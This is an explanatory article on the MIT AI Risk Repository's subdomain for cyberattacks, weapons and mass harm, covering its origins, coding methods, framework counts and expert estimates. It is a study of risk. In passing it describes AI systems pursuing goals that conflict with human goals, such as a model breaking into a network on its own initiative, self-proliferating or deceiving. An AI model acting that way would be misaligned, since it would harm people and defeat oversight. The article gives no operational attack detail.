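# Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in the MIT AI Risk Repository (subdomain 4.2)

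## What the repository is and what subdomain 4.2 covers

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks from artificial intelligence, with two systems for classifying them. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies progress in computing, released it in August 2024 with partners at the University of Queensland, KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes its contents and method, and the journal *Patterns* published an updated version of the paper in March 2026. Subdomain 4.2, one of the repository's 24 categories, covers the risk that people will use AI to carry out cyberattacks, develop or use weapons, or cause mass harm.

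The team built the repository because many researchers, companies and public bodies had published lists of AI risks without coordinating, and the lists used terms inconsistently. Two lists could use the heading "privacy" for different things, and Slattery and colleagues found the same inconsistency with "existential risks". Even the meaning of "risk" varied. Only twelve of the 74 lists that the 2026 version draws on (its "source frameworks") define the word explicitly. One defines it as "the impact of uncertainty on objectives", while several others combine the probability of a harm with its severity. A regulator comparing two lists could not easily tell whether they agreed. The team borrowed a broad definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, in which an AI risk is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI.

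### The database and the two taxonomies

The database is the first of the repository's three parts. Each row is one risk entry, a category or subcategory of risk quoted from a source framework, with a page number so readers can trace it. The 2026 version has 1,725 entries, and anyone may copy the spreadsheet.

The repository includes only frameworks that cover many kinds of AI risk, not those devoted to a single kind or industry. A specialist taxonomy of AI and biological weapons would therefore not qualify, and subdomain 4.2 records how general surveys of AI risk describe such dangers. The entries also have no rating of likelihood or severity, so an AI-assisted nerve agent and a slightly cheaper piece of malware (software written to damage computers or break into them) each count as one entry.

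The second part, the Causal Taxonomy, sorts entries by how a risk comes about. It has three variables:

- **Entity** is whoever or whatever causes the risk by a decision or action: a human, an AI system, or "other".
- **Intent** is whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional), an unexpected one (unintentional), or "other".
- **Timing** is whether the risk arises before deployment, after it, or "other". Deployment here means that end users, and not only developers, are using the product.

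"Other" covers entries that are ambiguous or span more than one option. The coders, the researchers who assigned entries to categories, classified each risk as its source framework presented it and tried not to infer what its authors meant. While developing the timing variable, they used the sentence "AI may be used to create bioweapons" as their example of a post-deployment risk.

The Domain Taxonomy, the third part, sorts the same entries by the kind of hazard or harm. Its seven domains, which include discrimination, misinformation and failures of AI systems themselves, are divided into the 24 subdomains. The team kept the two taxonomies separate because the source frameworks were of two kinds that could not be merged. Some explain how, when or why an AI system becomes dangerous but include little about particular harms, and others list harms without their causes. A user can combine the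 taxonomies to find, for example, only the weapons risks that a source framework attributes to human intent.

Domain 4, "Malicious actors and misuse", has three subdomains. Subdomain 4.1 covers disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.2 covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; and 4.3 covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

### The definition of 4.2

The short form of Slattery and colleagues' definition covers three uses of AI. The first is to develop cyber weapons, for instance "by coding cheaper, more effective malware". The second is to "develop new or enhance existing weapons", such as lethal autonomous weapons, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and high-yield explosives. The usual abbreviation is CBRNE when explosives are included. The third is to "use weapons to cause mass harm".

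*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which now houses the repository, uses a shorter definition. It drops explosives from the list of weapons and ends with "or otherwise cause mass harm". Read literally, this is wider than the original, because mass harm no longer has to involve a weapon. An attack that shut down a hospital network would count as a cyberattack under both definitions, but mass harm that involved neither malware nor anything ordinarily called a weapon would fit only the survey's.

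The paper's supplement has a much longer description, which one team member wrote from the subdomain's entries and all the authors reviewed. It synthesizes the source frameworks' claims, and most of its sentences describe what AI "could" or "may" do. It opens with the purposes that unite the category, which are to gain political or strategic advantage or to cause harm at scale.

Subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks first and in the most detail. According to the repository, AI tools can make attacks more frequent, severe and precise, partly because a hacker can use an AI assistant's coding ability to produce better malware more cheaply. People with little programming experience could also have a model write and improve malicious code for them, including code that copies itself from machine to machine or runs without supervision. Slattery and colleagues take these points from sources including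 a 2018 report by the insurer Allianz and a 2024 Google DeepMind study of AI assistants. Lower costs mostly help people who could already mount an attack to mount more of them, whereas lower skill requirements allow attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

For biological and chemical weapons, the claim is again that AI could let more people do the work and do it faster. AI systems with specialised knowledge of bioengineering could make it easier for more people to design new biological weapons. As an example of speed, Slattery and colleagues cite a 2022 *Scientific American* article about a small drug company whose generative AI system came up with 40,000 nerve agents in under six hours. The company did not make these substances, so the example covers only computer design, not production, storage or delivery. The rest of the CBRNE list gets even less detail. The short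 definition includes radiological weapons and high-yield explosives, but the long description does not explain how AI would help anyone build them, and nuclear weapons come up only in connection with the control of existing arsenals.

A lethal autonomous weapon can identify and attack targets without human oversight. AI's role here differs from its role in malware or nerve agents because it takes over a task that otherwise needs a person, choosing whom or what to strike. According to the description, AI could turn devices such as drones into lethal autonomous weapons, and it has already assisted in developing and using autonomous weapons.

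These weapons also don't fit neatly in a domain about misuse, because they can cause harm that nobody intended. A drone may hit the wrong target because its software performs badly in unfamiliar conditions or because its operators lose control of it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the risk is not limited to malicious actors or misuse. They still place autonomous weapons in 4.2 because they trace the risk in most cases to purposeful decisions by the people who control the weapon.

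States at war may also build AI into forces they already have. The examples range from AI-controlled air combat to AI as a "fail-safe" mechanism within a country's nuclear arsenal. A government with an army already has money and skill, so the danger lies in what the AI is connected to. This strand also fits the domain's title only loosely, because an air force that follows lawful orders is not a "malicious actor" in the everyday sense. Elsewhere in the supplement, the team says that domain 4 covers harm directed by "legitimate" actors, such as military and intelligence agencies, as well as by criminals and terrorists. Subdomain 6.4, on competitive dynamics, covers the race between states to acquire such systems.

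The last strand, mass harm, is about scale. Because AI can process large amounts of data quickly, an attacker could run several lines of attack at once and coordinate them for the greatest disruption. AI could automate the search for weaknesses in software that millions of people use, or help identify the parts of a national power grid whose loss would cause outages. It could also help someone plan the release of a biological agent. The motives given in the description are terrorism and disrupting law enforcement. Mass harm is hardly a separate kind of attack, since the grid example is a cyberattack or sabotage and the biological example is a weapon. In both, AI lets the same number of attackers hit more targets at once.

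### Where the neighbouring categories begin

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap, but each entry could go only into its most relevant subdomain. Some entries that relate to 4.2 may therefore be filed elsewhere.

Attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a company's chatbot so that it gives unsafe answers, belong to subdomain 2.2. Cyberattacks that use AI as a tool belong to 4.2, as when an intruder has a chatbot write malware and uses it against a company's payroll system. Subdomain 4.1 covers the use of AI to shape what people believe or to watch what they do, for example when a government links large sets of personal data to track its critics. Subdomain 4.3 covers deception for personal gain, such as a swindler cloning the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money.

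The Causal Taxonomy does little to distinguish these categories. The table gives Slattery and colleagues' figures for the share of entries in each category that the source frameworks present as caused by humans, as intentional, and as arising after deployment.

| Subdomain | Caused by humans | Intentional | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Attacks on AI systems and their vulnerabilities | 78% | 75% | 58% |
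| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, influence | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons, mass harm | 76% | 85% | 89% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, manipulation | 81% | 82% | 94% |

The three subdomains of domain 4 have almost the same profile, in which a person deliberately uses a finished product. Only 2.2 differs, and only in timing, because someone can plant or leave a weakness in an AI system during development. Subdomain 4.2 differs from 4.1 and 4.3 in the kind of harm. It is not purely a category of human misuse, since source frameworks present an AI system as the cause in 14% of its entries. Those entries are close to subdomain 7.2, which covers AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities, whoever or whatever uses them.

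Some cases are borderline under any reading of the definitions. Phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, is a common first step in a cyberattack. The long description discusses it under 4.1, although a scammer who poses as a trusted contact to obtain sensitive information appears under 4.3. A criminal who uses AI-written malware to blackmail a firm fits 4.2 because of the method and 4.3 because of the motive. A single coder decided where each entry went and consulted the team where that seemed useful. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way. Counts of entries in 4.2 therefore depend to some extent on one person's judgement about such cases.

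The subdomain's number also differs between sources. On the repository's own web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, as stored on 24 June 2026, fraud is 4.2 and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm is 4.3. The definitions are otherwise nearly word for word those of the paper. Slattery and colleagues use 4.2 for cyberattacks and weapons throughout their text and tables, as does MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, in its announcement of the repository. Elsewhere on the Initiative's site, the *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the taxonomy to reported real-world events, numbers fraud 4.3, as in the paper. Matching records by number alone could misclassify many incidents, because fraud accounts for 329 of the 426 that the tracker places in domain 4. Searching by the subdomain's name is safer.

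## 2021 to 2024: how the category was built

Subdomain 4.2 grew out of a much narrower category about computer code. In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The survey described 21 risks from language models (systems trained to predict text), grouped into six areas. One risk in the area "Malicious Uses" was "Assisting code generation for cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use".

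At the time, a person still had to check and correct code written by a language model. Weidinger and colleagues reasoned that if later models needed less correction, people could use them to produce malware or to help write the software behind harmful technologies such as autonomous weapons. They illustrated this with an invented request for a trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one, to break into the Panama Canal Authority's computers. The "weapons" in the heading were therefore weapons that run on code. The discussion of this risk does not mention chemical or biological weapons. The survey also left out models that combine language with vision or robotics, and dangers that depended on capabilities several years away.

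Weidinger and colleagues had little evidence for this risk, and they marked it as "anticipated" rather than "observed". The developers of a coding assistant based on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had suggested that such tools might lower the cost of polymorphic malware, which changes its features to evade detection. In a separate experiment, cybersecurity analysts had mistaken false threat reports written by the older GPT-2 for real ones, so an attacker might use such reports to distract them from genuine weaknesses. In neither case had anyone used code from a language model to attack a computer system.

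The conference version of the survey, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), appeared six months later. It kept both pieces of evidence but shortened the heading to "Assisting code generation for cyber security threats" and no longer mentioned weapons under it. It defined anticipated risks as those nobody had yet observed in language models but that were likely enough to merit attention. The paper is only sixteen pages long and covers anticipated risks briefly, which may be why it dropped the mention of weapons. The MIT team started from this version two years later.

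### The search and the choice of a starting taxonomy

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. The search terms combined words for artificial intelligence with "framework", "taxonomy" or "review" and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They included no words for weapons or hacking.

The database search and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. The team screened 7,945 with ASReview, a program that uses the screeners' decisions to predict which records are relevant. They left the other 9,343 unread once their stopping rules indicated that further screening would find little. After reading 91 documents in full, they kept 43, which contained 777 risk entries. Of the 43 documents, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations to and from documents the team already had, and nine from expert suggestions.

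Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose an existing taxonomy, code a sample of their data against it, and revise the categories wherever the data do not fit. They repeat the coding and revision until the taxonomy fits the data. This is faster than building categories from scratch, but the result depends partly on the taxonomy they start with.

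The team chose the 2022 taxonomy for several reasons. It had one of the most comprehensive sets of categories in the review, many of them common in other taxonomies, and its authors had revised it over several publications. It and its related papers were also among the most cited. In May 2024 Google Scholar listed 644 citations for the 2021 survey and 340 for the 2022 version. Citations are a better guide to influence than to accuracy, though. That influence may also have made the taxonomy's fit with other frameworks look better than it was, since later frameworks could have borrowed their categories from Weidinger's team.

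The taxonomy's main drawback was that it covered only language models, while the entries concerned AI of every kind. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a starting framework acts as a "lens" and can make the synthesis differ from what the original authors meant. They tried to limit this by coding the exact wording of each entry.

### Three rounds of revision

Slattery and colleagues gave the number 4.2 to the risk about cyber security threats in their table of the 2022 taxonomy. The category kept that number through three rounds of coding while its contents changed.

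| Stage | Subdomain 4.2 | Autonomous weapons | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 taxonomy | "Assisting code generation for cyber security threats" | No category | No category |
| After 100 entries | "Use of AI for cyberattacks, weapon development, or mass harm" | Separate category, 7.5 | No category |
| After 200 entries | Adds "or use" to weapon development | 7.5 no longer present | No category |
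| After all 777 entries | "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" | Named in the definition of 4.2 | Separate category, 7.2 |

The first round changed the category most. One author, Alexander Saeri, coded 100 entries and discussed the results with Peter Slattery. The entries that most often didn't fit were about the safety, failures and security of AI systems themselves, and the team added a seventh domain largely to hold them. Saeri and Slattery grouped other entries that didn't fit by theme and used the themes to add or rename subcategories.

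The 2022 taxonomy based the category on a language model's ability to help write code. The new 4.2 was based on the user's purpose and covered anything an AI system might contribute to an attack or a weapon. It could therefore include biological weapons, where the model might contribute scientific knowledge. The team's notes do not explain where the new wording came from. Weapons may have returned through the 2021 survey, because in this round the team added matching descriptions from Weidinger's other papers to its coding rules. Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 heading has an equivalent of "mass harm".

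At this stage the taxonomy also dropped the distinction between observed and anticipated risks. For 4.2, this removed the original paper's explicit warning that nobody had yet observed the harm. Entries based on speculation now received the same code as entries based on documented attacks.

Lethal autonomous weapons had their own category, 7.5, in the new domain on the capability and safety of AI systems, alongside categories for unreliable systems and for systems that pursue their own goals. In the second round, Saeri coded another 100 entries, rechecked the earlier ones and discussed them with colleagues. The next version dropped 7.5, and 4.2 covered the use of weapons as well as their development.

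The tables of changes give no reason for the removal of 7.5. Most likely, the team merged it into 4.2. The words "or use" appeared in the same revision, and a category limited to developing weapons would have suited poorly a risk that arises mostly when someone deploys one. The final definition of 4.2 also names lethal autonomous weapons. This is an inference from the successive tables, and the team may have moved some of the entries elsewhere, for example to the category for AI systems that perform unreliably.

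In the third round, the team coded the remaining 577 entries and split subdomain 7.2, on AI systems with dangerous capabilities, from 7.1, on AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals. The taxonomy released in August 2024 had 23 subdomains. The team later added a 24th, on risks from several AI systems interacting, and left the name of 4.2 unchanged.

### Autonomous weapons as misuse

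Moving autonomous weapons from domain 7 to domain 4 made them appear to be a problem of what people choose to do with AI rather than a problem of AI safety. Slattery and colleagues justify the move by saying that purposeful decisions lie behind the risk "in most cases".

A deliberate decision to deploy an AI system is not enough to make its failures misuse. A hospital that uses an AI system to rank patients for treatment does so deliberately, yet the team files bad rankings under 7.3, the subdomain for AI systems that lack capability or robustness. An army that sends out a weapon able to choose its own targets also acts deliberately, but unlike the hospital, it means to harm someone, though not necessarily the person the weapon hits.

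"In most cases" is also a judgement about how to conceptualise the risk, and the team gives no count of autonomous-weapon entries to support it. The closest figure is for 4.2 as a whole. Source frameworks present only 3% of its entries as unintentional, so accidents with autonomous weapons can make up very little of the subdomain. Either general surveys of AI risk seldom describe such accidents, or the coders put them in other categories. Someone studying how these weapons malfunction would also need to search 7.3 and probably 7.4, on lack of transparency, which discusses military decisions that could kill many people.

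### The overlap with dangerous capabilities

The third round created a boundary that is harder to draw, between 4.2 and subdomain 7.2. Subdomain 7.2 covers AI systems that develop, obtain or receive capabilities that could cause mass harm, including weapons development and cyber-offence. Under its definition, the harm may come from "malicious human actors", from AI systems with goals of their own, or from a failure in the system. A case in which a terrorist develops a weapon with a chatbot's help would therefore fit both subdomains. The longer description of 7.2 gives the example of a model that guides a human collaborator through the creation of a weapon.

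In practice the two subdomains differ mainly in who or what acts. This is the "entity" variable of the Causal Taxonomy, and Slattery and colleagues' figures show a sharp contrast:

| How source frameworks present the risk | 4.2 | 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by humans | 76% | 7% |
| Caused by AI | 14% | 90% |
| Caused by humans, intentionally | 75% | 1% |
| Caused by AI, intentionally | 7% | 67% |

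A criminal using a model to write malware would normally fall under 4.2, and a model breaking into a computer network to pursue its own goal under 7.2. This distinction, based on who acts, works for most entries, but it is not part of either definition and the coders did not apply it consistently. For example, the MIT team recorded AI as the only acting entity in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 source framework by Shevlane and colleagues, but placed entries from it in both 4.2 and 7.2.

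Part of the difficulty is that the coders followed the wording of the source. "Terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen" and "AI could design pathogens for terrorists" describe the same danger, but the first has a human subject and the second an AI system. A coder who follows the wording closely could assign them to different entities and then to different subdomains. The team encountered a version of this problem while building the Causal Taxonomy, when the entity variable was still called "actor". An outside expert objected that the word confused AI agents with AI tools, pointing out that people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team changed the name to "entity", but coders must still decide whether to attribute the harm to the tool or its user. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to either humans or AI simplifies cases in which the harm arises from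 the two together.

A search of subdomain 4.2 alone will therefore miss some entries about weapons and cyberattacks, most likely those that describe what a model can do without specifying who would use it.

### One code for each entry

Many entries cover several harms. Unlike the Causal Taxonomy, the Domain Taxonomy has no "other" option, so the coder must still choose one category.

The entry "Abuse & Misuse", from a 2023 framework by Sherman and Eisenberg, for example, covers AI systems that people use "maliciously or irresponsibly". It gives deepfakes, automated cyberattacks and invasive surveillance as examples. Only the cyberattacks clearly belong in 4.2. Surveillance belongs in 4.1, and deepfakes could go in 4.1 if someone uses them for propaganda, or in 4.3 if someone uses them for fraud or humiliation. Yet the whole entry has one domain code, 4.2, according to PromptRiskDB's *Abuse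 & Misuse*, a page on an unofficial site that republishes entries from the repository. Slattery and colleagues' own table is consistent with this, since it lists the framework under 4.2 but not under 4.1 or 4.3. However, the table covers whole frameworks, so it cannot confirm the code of an individual entry.

If the copy is right, a general statement about misuse counts as an entry on cyberattacks and weapons, although it does not mention weapons. The coding also does not record that the framework raises surveillance and deepfakes. The team coded some entries to a domain without choosing a subdomain, and could have done the same here. "Abuse & Misuse" is close to the title of domain 4, and coding it there would not have required the team to rank its three examples.

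Another coder might have made that choice. Three authors divided the coding, with only one person coding each entry. Slattery and colleagues report extensive calibration, but say that having two people extract and code every entry would have reduced the risk of bias or error. The usual check is to have people code the same entries independently and calculate how far their agreement exceeds chance. The team recommends doing this with coders from outside the group. Without such a test, the boundaries between 4.2 and neighbouring subdomains are most reliable for entries that describe a single, specific harm, such as a criminal using AI to write malware, and least reliable for broad entries like "Abuse & Misuse".

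## August 2024 to March 2026: how many source frameworks include it

A source framework counts as including subdomain 4.2 if the MIT team placed at least one of its risk entries there. The framework does not have to cite the subdomain, and most could not have, because the category got its present name only in 2024. For example, a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues and the 2018 Allianz report discuss hacking or weapons in their own terms, and the MIT team later coded those passages to 4.2.

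### Four releases

The repository has grown through four releases, which MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists with rounded numbers of entries.

| Release | Frameworks added | Running total | Entries added |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 43 | about 770 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 56 | about 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 65 | about 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 74 | about 200 |

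The last column adds up to 1,870, more than the 1,725 entries in the March 2026 paper, which also covers 74 frameworks, so the numbers of entries added are only rough. They still show how much frameworks differ in detail, since the first 43 averaged about 18 entries each and the nine added in April 2025 averaged more than 60. A few very long lists can therefore change the percentage of entries in a subdomain, whereas each framework counts only once towards the percentage of frameworks that include it.

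The team found the later frameworks through recommendations from experts, framework authors and a public form, rather than by repeating its April 2024 database search. Slattery and colleagues report that they received 44 recommendations between May 2024 and March 2025 and accepted 22. They received another 78 by December 2025 and accepted nine.

### Sixty per cent of frameworks, five per cent of entries

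In the 2024 version, 54% of the coded frameworks had at least one entry in 4.2 (the subdomain's document share). Three other subdomains had higher document shares: unfair discrimination, loss of privacy, and AI systems that lack capability or robustness. By March 2026, the document share of 4.2 had risen to 60%, second only to unfair discrimination at 63%. Its risk share, the percentage of entries that fall in the subdomain, was 5% in both versions.

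Subdomain 4.2 appears in 43 of 72 frameworks, or 60%. This count leaves out two of the 74 documents because they contained no risks that the team could code to the Domain Taxonomy. Of the 41 frameworks coded in 2024, 22 had an entry in 4.2, and so did 21 of the 31 added later.

The team gave a domain code to 1,506 of the 1,725 entries, and about 75 of those (5%) are in 4.2. That is an average of fewer than two for each of the 43 frameworks. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the database, lists 72 entries for the subdomain. The first 50 in its alphabetical list come from 30 frameworks, and half of those frameworks appear only once. Surveys of AI risk typically have one heading for malicious use or weapons, and perhaps a second for cyberattacks.

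Subdomain 4.2 accounts for 5% of the risk entries, slightly more than the 4% or so it would hold if entries were spread evenly over the 24 subdomains. The share of frameworks that include it is more unusual. The average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, so a typical subdomain appears in about a third of frameworks, and 4.2 appears in nearly twice as many.

Subdomain 7.2, on AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities, has the same risk share but a document share of only 26%, or 19 frameworks with about four entries each. Frameworks that cover dangerous capabilities tend to have separate entries for deception, persuasion, cyber-offence, self-proliferation and so on, while misuse for attacks or weapons more often has a single entry.

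The blurred boundary between subdomains 4.2 and 7.2 makes little difference to the share of frameworks with entries in 4.2. In 2024 only eight frameworks had entries in 7.2, and six of them also had entries in 4.2, so counting frameworks with an entry in either subdomain would have raised the total from 22 to 24 out of 41.

Neither share measures how dangerous a risk is. Only about a quarter of frameworks include 7.2, but Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists both 7.2 and 4.2 among the five risks that surveyed experts considered most likely to end in catastrophe.

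### Why the document share rose

The rise from 54% to 60% could mean that authors have become more concerned about weapons and cyberattacks. It could also come from the change in how the team found frameworks. Slattery and colleagues' tables record how each of the original documents entered the repository, so readers can compare the two explanations.

| How the team found the framework | Coded frameworks | With an entry in 4.2 | Share |
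|---|---|---|---|
| Database search, 2024 | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Following citations, 2024 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Expert suggestions, 2024 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Recommendations after the first release | 31 | 21 | 68% |

From the start, recommended frameworks were more likely to include 4.2. Before the first release, six of the eight that experts recommended did so, compared with 16 of the 33 that the team found by searching or following citations. Every framework added since that release came from a recommendation. People who recommend documents to an AI risk project may be more interested in catastrophic misuse than the average author in an academic database.

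The numbers are too small to show whether frameworks became more likely to include 4.2. Of the 31 later frameworks, 21 included it, compared with about 17 if they had done so at the 2024 rate. A change in coding practice could also account for some of the difference. One author both extracted and coded the entries from the second release on, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024).

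### Who causes the harm

Most entries in 4.2 still describe people deliberately using a deployed AI system. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of intentional risks fell from 93% to 85%, the share arising after deployment fell from 93% to 89%, and the share caused by AI fell from 19% to 14%. The 2024 percentages are consistent with a total of just 27 entries, five of which had AI as the cause. In 2026, about ten or eleven entries did, so their number roughly doubled even though their share fell.

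About half of these AI-caused entries describe the AI system as acting intentionally. Most of the others leave the intention unclear, and very few describe an accident. Two of the source frameworks can be identified from Slattery and colleagues' tables, because the tables list AI as the only acting entity in those frameworks. One is Shevlane and colleagues' framework, which is about testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. The other is a 2024 paper by Vidgen and colleagues that introduces a safety benchmark (a standard set of test prompts) from the industry consortium MLCommons.

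Both works are about testing models, which probably explains the "caused by AI" coding. A tester examines what the model does when someone asks for help with an attack, so the hazard is the model's response, though the person asking may be as malicious as in any other 4.2 entry. For these frameworks at least, "caused by AI" doesn't have to mean that a system attacks people on its own initiative.

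### What the entries describe

The Domain Taxonomy does not divide 4.2 any further, and Slattery and colleagues give no separate totals for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and autonomous weapons. However, their long description of the subdomain cites the source frameworks behind most of its claims, so the figures below are based on the citations in its 2024 version. A framework counts once for each kind of harm it is cited for.

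| Kind of harm | Source frameworks cited |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 14 |
| Biological or chemical weapons | 2 |
| Autonomous weapons, including armed drones | 3 |
| AI in states' conventional or nuclear forces | 3 |
| Terrorism or disruption of law enforcement, with no particular weapon | 1 |

These counts are not totals, because a summary cites examples rather than every relevant source, but the imbalance is large. In the first release, the literature behind "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" was mainly about cyberattacks, which fits the category's origin in a risk about computer code.

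Some later frameworks give CBRN weapons a separate heading. A 2025 framework by Chin examines six catastrophic risks, including CBRN threats and cyber-offence. PromptRiskDB lists two entries from it under 4.2. The same release added a framework by Tang and colleagues on AI systems that do scientific work. It sorts risks by scientific field, with separate classes for chemical, biological and radiological risks.

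Dividing the entries by kind of harm would require a rule for mixed cases, because many cover more than one. For example, the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 by the Chinese standards body National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), warns in one entry, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, that AI could greatly reduce what non-experts need to know to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons that find and exploit software weaknesses automatically. A count by kind of weapon could put it under CBRN, cyber or both. The team coded it as human, intentional and after deployment, the usual combination for the subdomain.

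"Weaponization", from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) by Hendrycks and Mazeika, is even broader. It covers AI systems that outperform humans in aerial combat, new chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks and control of nuclear silos. Much of the entry is about what armed forces and researchers are already doing, whereas TC260's is about what non-experts might do. It presents current uses as a possible "onramp" to worse outcomes.

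Another entry on PromptRiskDB covers both autonomous weapons, where AI is part of the weapon, and engineered pathogens, where AI is a research tool. A fourth entry covers only cyberattacks. It predicts that AI will find critical weaknesses in a target, increase the scale of attacks and discover new ways in. It lists power grids, financial systems and weapons management systems as possible targets.

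Critch and Russell's 2023 taxonomy is one of the frameworks that classify risks by how they come about. The description of 4.2 cites it for terrorism and the disruption of law enforcement. It covered only four subdomains in the 2024 coding, including 4.2. Its treatment of deliberate harm is short, but the taxonomy has the same weight in the count as a framework with separate sections on malware, pathogens and drones.

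### Forty thousand molecules

The coders recorded each framework's claims without checking whether they were true. For example, the list of recent developments in Hendrycks and Mazeika's entry includes the statement that "AlphaFold has discovered new chemical weapons", which PromptRiskDB reproduces from the repository.

AlphaFold is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The statement appears to refer to an experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They generated the molecules with a drug company's own software, not AlphaFold.

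The nerve-agent example in Slattery and colleagues' description of 4.2 seems to come from the same experiment. They write that the company used AI to "develop 40,000 chemical nerve agents", which overstates the result. The software proposed 40,000 molecules that met a threshold the researchers had set, based partly on predicted toxicity. Some were known nerve agents, including VX, but many were new structures whose effects nobody had measured, and the toxicity predictions for them might have been wrong.

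The experiment is good evidence that AI can quickly suggest dangerous chemicals to people who already know the field. It is weak evidence about whether a group without chemists could carry out an attack, because it stopped at computer design.

Neither mistake changes the share of documents that include subdomain 4.2, since Hendrycks and Mazeika's framework would include it even without the sentence about AlphaFold. But a reader who treats the two passages as separate evidence would count one computer experiment twice.

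### Related frameworks and missing ones

Some of the 43 frameworks are successive versions of the same work. The repository counts three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and all three include 4.2. The team coded the first two as covering the same 13 subdomains. The repository also counts the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* and its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, as two frameworks, and does the same for versions 0.5 and 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark.

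If each of these groups counted as one framework, 39 of 68 frameworks (57%) would include the subdomain. The duplicates raise the share of documents that include it by only about two percentage points.

Borrowing between authors is harder to correct for. At least 27 of the 74 documents are reviews of existing literature, so many of their risks come from earlier publications, possibly including other source frameworks. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery, who helped build the repository, also co-wrote one of the frameworks it counts, a 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks that has four entries in 4.2 on PromptRiskDB. The 43 frameworks show that surveys of AI risk now routinely include this risk, but they are not 43 independent assessments of it.

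Other features of the method may make the document share too low. The long description of 4.2 cites Kilian and colleagues (2023) for the claim that AI could make cyberattacks more frequent and severe, but the team coded their framework under domain 4 as a whole and none of its subdomains, so it doesn't count toward 4.2. Each entry can also have only one code, so a passage that mentions cyberattacks among other things may be counted under a different one.

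IBM's AI Risk Atlas may be a similar case. It has an entry called "dangerous use", but Slattery and colleagues code the atlas under 4.1 and 4.3, not 4.2, and don't explain why. A coder could reasonably have thought the heading too general for a category about attacks and weapons, although "Abuse & Misuse" was coded 4.2. Adding IBM's atlas and Kilian and colleagues' framework would raise the total for 4.2 to 45 out of 72 (62.5%), level with unfair discrimination, so its second place depends on two coding decisions. A similar check might add frameworks to unfair discrimination too.

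The largest omission is work on a single category of risk, which the team excluded deliberately. It added this rule after registering its plan for the review, to keep only the most relevant documents. It did not apply the rule very strictly, since the database includes a taxonomy devoted to the misuse of generative AI. The team also excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and anything not in English. These rules suit a project that compares broad surveys, but they remove much of the specialist work on cyberattacks and weapons.

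## 2025 and 2026: expert estimates and evidence for each kind of harm

The repository's entries have no rating of likelihood or severity, so its team asked experts to estimate both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 272 experts expected from the 24 subdomains between late 2025 and late 2030. The experts estimated a 21% chance that risks in subdomain 4.2 would cause a catastrophe in that time, and a 21.5% chance for subdomain 7.2, which covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

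### The survey and its results

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. Participants came from 37 countries and needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. They rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the 21% is the average judgement of 84 people.

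For each subdomain, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The top level meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably serious intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their current efforts but add no measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

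| | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons, mass harm | 7.2 Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who declared expertise | 84 | 120 |
| Mean severity, business as usual (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 12% |
| Share of all experts naming it a top-three concern | 26.8% | 21.6% |

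The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They indicate how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, not how likely the experts are to be right.

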